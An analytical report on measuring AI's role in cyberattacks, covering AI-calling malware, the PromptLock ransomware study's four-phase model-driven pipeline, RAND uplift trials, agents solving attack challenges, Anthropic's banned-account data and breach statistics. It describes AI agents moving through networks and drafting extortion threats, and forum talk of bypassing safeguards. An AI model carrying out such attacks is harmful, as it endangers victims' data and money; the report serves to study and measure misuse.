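AI may have added more to QUIETVAULT. The malware looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and used them to find secrets beyond the tokens it was designed to steal. A model might recognise a password in an unusual place that the programmer of a fixed search had not anticipated. Google does not report how many extra secrets QUIETVAULT found.

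None of these programs used AI to run a campaign. Someone still had to choose the victims, get the malware onto their machines and decide what to do with the stolen material. PROMPTSTEAL sent its results to the attackers, not to the model, so the model couldn't use them to plan another step. GTG-1002's framework did return results to Claude, which used them to decide what to try next. Counting both as "AI-powered attacks" would group a program that gets a few commands from a model with an agent that moves through a network.

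Later malware came closer to an agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns, so it can respond to what is happening on the phone. However, its goal is supplied separately from the model's fixed instructions. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

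### PromptLock and the laboratory study

ESET (2025) called PromptLock a proof of concept when it announced the program on 27 August 2025. Its researchers had found copies on VirusTotal but did not know where they came from. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, later told CyberScoop (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*) that his team had uploaded the program during final testing. In a notice dated 3 September, ESET (2025) said that the prototype in the team's study closely resembled its samples.

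*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the program, tested whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack on one computer after an attacker had got in. The researchers prepared 30 sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each set contained 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones that the model was supposed to find. They tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, one about six times the size of the other.

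The program worked in four phases:

1. It had the model write code to examine the computer and list its files.
2. The model picked out files that looked sensitive and wrote code to read them.
3. The model chose whether to copy, encrypt or destroy those files, and then wrote the code to do it.
4. The model wrote a ransom note.

The models checked the result after each piece of code ran and could try again. They did much better in some phases than others. Both listed 98% of the files, but the smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive ones and the larger model 69%. On the industrial controller, these figures fell to 38% and 48%, perhaps because a file that keeps a machine running looks less private than a list of passwords. The models carried out the chosen action on 90% and 96% of the files they had selected.

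The larger model often refused to read the contents of sensitive files. The smaller one refused less often but made more programming errors. Its encryption code ran successfully in eight cases, but only one of those versions followed the intended method correctly. Most of the errors were fixable, but a few could have made the files unrecoverable, which would be a problem for a criminal selling the decryption key.

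Raz and colleagues report that every run produced a personalised ransom note, but in their detailed example the model refused to read the files and the note was not personalised. The larger model refused often enough that many of its notes must have relied on file names and other details from the computer.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. Raz and colleagues compare this with the teams and infrastructure that traditional ransomware requires. But their program didn't break in, move to other computers, negotiate or collect a payment, so the comparison leaves out much of what those teams do. They also didn't run a conventional ransomware program on the same files, so the study shows that the technique can work but not how much the model added.

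The model also had limited independence. Raz and colleagues wrote the sequence of phases into the program, including the request for a ransom note. If a criminal had used the program on a real victim, the move from stolen files to a threat would have been model-carried, because Raz and colleagues had specified it in advance.

### Evidence of a new ability

The 2025 reports contain no clear case of attackers using AI to do something no human could. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still reported no state-backed groups achieving "breakthrough capabilities".

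Google's May report contains a stronger candidate. A criminal group had an exploit for a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in a popular system administration tool. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login check. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The group planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and may have stopped the attack.

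Human researchers also find zero-days, so this was new to the public record of AI misuse but not to hacking. The group could have gained a lot of skill, depending on what its members could do before. According to Google, the flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, and conventional scanners are designed to find other kinds of error. AI may therefore have found something that scanners would have missed.

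### Trials and competitions

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to evaluate what a model could contribute to misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities, and human uplift trials. Only the uplift trials compare people who have AI with similar people who don't.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind among the available studies. The research organisation RAND ran the test for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 157 participants access to leading AI models and asked everyone to attempt three complete attacks in a test environment. The participants included novices and people with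 more technical experience, but no expert hackers.

AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests AI helped them get started more than finish.

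Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them, but AI may still have had an effect. In an invented example, 30% of 40 novices succeed without AI and 48% of another 40 succeed with it. The 95% margin of error on that 18-point difference is about 21 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 39.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures are also uncertain. Refusals slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

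RAND then gave the same challenges to a coding agent, Claude Code, running two newer Claude models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze. In the original trial, people with chatbots had up to eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges.

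This RAND test is the strongest evidence that AI can now replace skill in some attacks. No new group of people took part, so it isn't a second randomised trial, and RAND changed two things at once by using newer models and letting them run commands themselves. One model also built on progress another model had already made on a target, so its time and cost may understate the work involved. No one was defending the targets.

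The two RAND studies help explain the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts. Participants in the first study used chatbots, much as OpenAI's malware developer did, and showed little measurable gain. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 used a coding agent, so the first study's weak results don't contradict what Anthropic reported about those actors. The second study doesn't confirm Anthropic's 2025 claims either, because it tested models released later.

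Competitions provide larger samples but less reliable comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted up to 36 security challenges. The AI teams completed significantly more of them, but nobody assigned the teams at random, so stronger teams may have been more likely to enter with AI. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained most and less-skilled teams did worse, the opposite of what RAND saw among its novices. Perhaps experts are better at directing an agent and spotting its mistakes, while the RAND novices mostly needed help with basics.

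*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a systems engineer with no hacking experience who used an AI agent to solve four of five competition challenges. The engineer, the study's main subject, was also one of the researchers, and a sample of one can't establish how much a typical beginner would gain.

Tests without human participants measure only what a model can do by itself. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps against a company network. Performance kept rising as the researchers allowed the models more computing power. A criminal gains from this ability only if the model does the job better, faster or more cheaply than the criminal's other options.

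### Measuring uplift in real attacks

Researchers can't run a randomized trial of criminals' use of AI, but publishers of threat reports could still usefully compare attacks that used AI with similar attacks that didn't. For both, they could report how many people worked on the operation, how many hours they spent on each victim and how often they succeeded. Leaks such as LockBit's might provide some of the missing figures for attacks without AI.

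A ban also provides a rough test of what the AI added. If GTG-5004 stopped releasing working updates after losing access to Claude, that would support Anthropic's claim that the seller depended on it. If the updates continued, the seller was either more skilled than Anthropic thought or had switched to another model. Anthropic reports the ban but not what the seller did afterwards. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security firms build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would make it easier to follow up on such cases.

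Researchers would need different measurements to find out whether AI helps attackers link channels. The challenges in the RAND trial tested whether people could break into computers, and none required them to turn stolen files into a threat or a payment. For extortion, useful measures would be the time between the theft and the first demand, and the number of victims each operator could threaten in a week. Anthropic published neither figure for GTG-2002.

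## Estimating how common such operations are

Even a precise measurement of what AI added to one extortion campaign wouldn't show how many such campaigns there were. Threat reports don't give either of the counts needed to calculate a rate, which are the number of attacks in which criminals used AI in a certain way and the total number of attacks in the same period.

Companies choose which misuse cases to publish, and they have good reason to feature a campaign against 17 organisations and leave out another routine request for help with a phishing email. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts and chooses ten of them to write about, and in four of those ten the AI carried a result from one channel to another. The share of all 1,000 accounts in which the AI did this could be anything from 0.4% to 99.4%.

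Each company also sees only its own service and can describe only the people it caught. Anthropic found GTG-2002 because its staff went looking, so a similar operator might have escaped notice. Choosing striking cases makes AI-assisted attacks look more advanced than they usually are, and leaving out undetected attacks makes them look rarer than they are. Nobody knows the size of either error, so readers can't correct for them, and a well-documented case shows only that such an operation happened at least once.

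### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts and investigators had found others. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

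Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the sample isn't random. They don't say how many other accounts Anthropic banned. Selecting for detail may have favoured users of Claude Code, who made up 80% of the sample, because a coding agent leaves a fuller record than a chatbot.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other tools | 69% (574 accounts) |
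| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The 69% covers everything from malware to scripts that manage online accounts automatically. It is a share of the people Anthropic had already banned for cyber misuse, so it doesn't mean that 69% of hackers write malware with AI or that 69% of attacks involve such malware.

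Lateral movement is the table's best indication of how many accounts resembled GTG-2002 or GTG-1002, where Claude worked inside victims' networks, but even this figure may be too high. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which analyses 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same project, explains that the data include both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had it carry the technique out. Some of the people behind the 54 accounts may therefore have received a script and run it themselves, or never run it.

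Movement between machines shows up far more often in investigations of real break-ins than among the accounts Anthropic banned. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of cases handled by Google's incident-response firm, lists remote services, the ordinary way to log in to another computer, at 30.6% among the techniques it saw in 2025. Fewer than 12 of Anthropic's 832 accounts, or under 1.5%, used Claude for remote services. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because Mandiant's cases begin with a successful break-in and many of the banned users may never have got into a network. But the gap fits Guru and colleagues' conclusion that most attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it to make decisions once inside.

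### Why the risk scores rose

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Suppose someone has clear criminal intent and gets working malware from Claude, but has no known victim. With invented values of 30, 30 and 0, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 60. Anthropic wanted to notice such a person before the malware reached anyone, so it chose addition. The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so rising scores don't necessarily mean that more attacks are succeeding.

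The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Most of that shift was probably from low to medium, since Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of its 793 accounts, at most seven, were rated high or critical.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better detection could account for all of it. In an invented example, 200 higher-risk and 400 lower-risk people misuse a model in each half-year, so the true share of higher-risk people stays at 33%.

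| | Higher-risk people caught | Lower-risk people caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 70 of 200 | 140 of 400 | 33% |
| Second half, with better detection of serious attacks | 180 of 200 | 140 of 400 | 56% |

The study's midpoint fell around September 2025, shortly after Anthropic announced that it was building new detection tools in response to GTG-2002. Verizon lists the number of "detection hits" among the signals behind Anthropic's risk ratings. If those hits count towards the score, a new detector could raise an account's score even if its owner behaved as before.

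Anthropic's evidence for a real change is that the mix of techniques also shifted. Between the two halves, looking up the user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. More people using Claude inside networks would produce this shift, but so would detectors designed to catch activity there. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by counting only accounts caught with methods it used throughout the year.

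Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The rise from 33% to 56% can't establish this, because a share can go up while the total falls.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK entries, but no entry covers the orchestration that set GTG-1002 apart. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score and used 30 techniques, above the median of 16, but several accounts rated low risk used more. Ranking accounts by number of techniques would therefore not have singled it out.

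A list of an attacker's actions doesn't show how the attacker got from one to the next. "Scan, log in, copy files" could describe a person who reads each result and types the next command, or an agent that does all three unattended.

Verizon's test of whether AI was producing unusual attacks has the same limitation. For each technique in the accounts, its analysts counted the known malicious programs that used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. People were mostly asking Claude for help with familiar techniques, but the test can't detect new ways of combining them.

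Anthropic is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. It wants categories for behaviour that connects techniques, such as running a whole attack or selecting targets autonomously. The new categories would make a case like GTG-1002 easier to find, but they wouldn't necessarily distinguish an agent that stays inside a network from one that uses a stolen file to threaten someone.

Links between channels would be hard to find in the current data for other reasons too. Anthropic banned these accounts under its rules on cyber misuse, so someone who used Claude only for romance scams may not be in the sample. ATT&CK mainly describes what happens to computer systems. It has an entry for phishing, so an account's list could include both a deceptive message and the login that followed, but the list wouldn't show whether Claude used the password or the operator typed it in.

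A list of GTG-2002's techniques would probably include scanning, credential theft and data collection, much like the list for a spy who never contacted a victim. It would miss the important step, in which Claude turned a church's donor records into a proposed threat, because that step depends on what the data were for. The summaries that Guru and colleagues started from may contain such details. If Anthropic reread them and recorded each hand-off between channels and whether AI or a person made it, it could publish the first figure for the share of banned accounts in which AI linked channels, though not for the share of all attacks.

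### What criminals write on open forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, looked for AI use in what criminals tell each other. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, they searched the centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for terms such as "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding". They kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

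The researchers used software to sort these threads into topics and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The researchers selected threads at random, by topic and by using a language model to find talk of AI-assisted coding. Relying on the model's selection alone would have been misleading, because such talk was far more common there than in the random sample.

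Hughes and colleagues found much more interest in AI than successful use of it up to the end of 2025. Forum members talked at length about "dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safety restrictions, but mostly to ask for free access or to speculate. AI saved some time for people who could already program, but beginners gained little, partly because they could already get ready-made scripts that worked. The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software flaw, and no market for AI agents that would run criminals' servers or networks of infected computers.

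AI had made more difference to low-profit schemes that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even in those schemes, people did much of the work by hand. AI companies' safeguards also seemed to help. By late 2024, members were complaining that ways around them often stopped working within a week.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and found that, from January, forum members had adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as ordinary programmers were doing. Most used it for the general software that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Threads by people who had finished an AI-assisted project but couldn't make money from it were also common. Members who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative work and running bots.

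The two studies found different main uses of AI. In the data to the end of 2025, forum members used it mainly for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, while most of Anthropic's banned accounts used it to build malware or other tools. Selection probably explains part of that difference, because Anthropic included only accounts banned for cyber misuse. The studies also disagree about beginners. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skilled people were using Claude in live operations, while Hughes and colleagues think only people with existing skills used it effectively. Both could be right, because Anthropic's data include attempts that may have failed, whereas the Cambridge researchers looked for signs that the tools had worked.

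The forum study provides little evidence about the operations that matter most here, because it covered forums that anyone can join and left out invitation-only groups, organised crime and state hackers. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 would fall outside it, and so would GTG-2002 unless its operator posted about the work on these forums. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were bringing large gains, guides and tools based on it would have appeared for sale. That is a good argument about methods that someone could package for beginners, but a weaker one about extortionists, who earn more by keeping a working method private.

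Some discussion may also have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. The data end in July, so they don't cover the campaigns the FBI warned about in December 2026.

### Counting from the victims' side

Unlike AI companies, firms that investigate break-ins have a set of known attacks to use as the total when calculating a share. Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mainly from November 2024 to October 2025, but its main findings don't give the share that involved AI.

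In Verizon's report, 31% is the share of breaches that began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) instead presents 31% as the share of breaches involving AI-assisted attacks.

Verizon did look for an indirect effect of AI. Phishing made up 44% of the ways of getting in that Anthropic's banned users sought help with, but it started only 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. So AI doesn't seem to have made phishing a more common way into companies. Criminals could still have used AI in a growing share of those attacks, to write emails they would otherwise have written themselves.

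Mandiant's review gives examples of AI use but no rate. In an online summary also titled *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. This judgement about causes doesn't rule out AI involvement, since an attacker who gets in through a weak password may still use a coding agent afterwards.

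Kutscher also reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to the first group now often installing the second group's malware during the break-in. These transfers take place between criminals within the network channel, so their speed is not evidence that an AI made the connection.

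Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 750 cases, acknowledges that much of attackers' AI use takes place on their own systems, where investigators can't observe it. The company nevertheless concludes that AI use became routine in 2025. It notes that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 a year earlier. That figure covers attacks with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

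According to the same report, 87% of intrusions involved several "attack surfaces". These are technical areas such as individual computers, cloud services and login systems, so an intrusion could involve several of them without leaving the network channel.

One of its cases does include a link between channels. An unskilled attacker had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for the extortion, so the attacker asked a language model for one, including deadlines and pressure tactics. The attacker then recorded a video threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script from a screen. The AI planned the threat and a person delivered it, so the link was operator-carried. Investigators could tell AI was involved partly because the attacker was careless. In another case, the firm's negotiators suspected AI because an extortionist's replies were unusually consistent in tone and timing, but prepared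 templates could produce the same pattern.

IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", 56% more than the year before, based on research at 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* gives the previous year's figure as 16%, which is consistent with a rise of about 56%. But it describes the 16% as a share of data breaches in general. If that total included accidental breaches, part of the increase comes from leaving them out in 2026.

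The larger problem is that victims may not know an attacker used AI. The law firm Alston & Bird describes IBM's research as a survey and notes that deepfake impersonation was the largest category of AI-driven attack. An employee may realise afterwards that a voice or video was fake, but nobody at the company would normally see an agent choosing which files to copy. IBM's figure may therefore be a fair measure of how often organisations believe they have encountered AI, but a poor measure of how often agents operate inside their networks. Police statistics drawn from victims' complaints would have the same weakness.

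CrowdStrike's figure measures only growth. News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025, which could mean a rise from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. The wording also suggests that CrowdStrike counted all attacks by groups it had labelled as AI users, the same method that undermined the withdrawn ransomware statistic.

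Investigators could produce a more useful estimate by classifying each case as AI involved, AI not involved or impossible to tell. Suppose that in 100 intrusions they find clear signs of AI in 10, rule it out in 20 and can't tell in the other 70. The true share involving AI is then between 10% and 80%. A firm that published only the 10% would leave out any cases where attackers used AI without leaving clear evidence.
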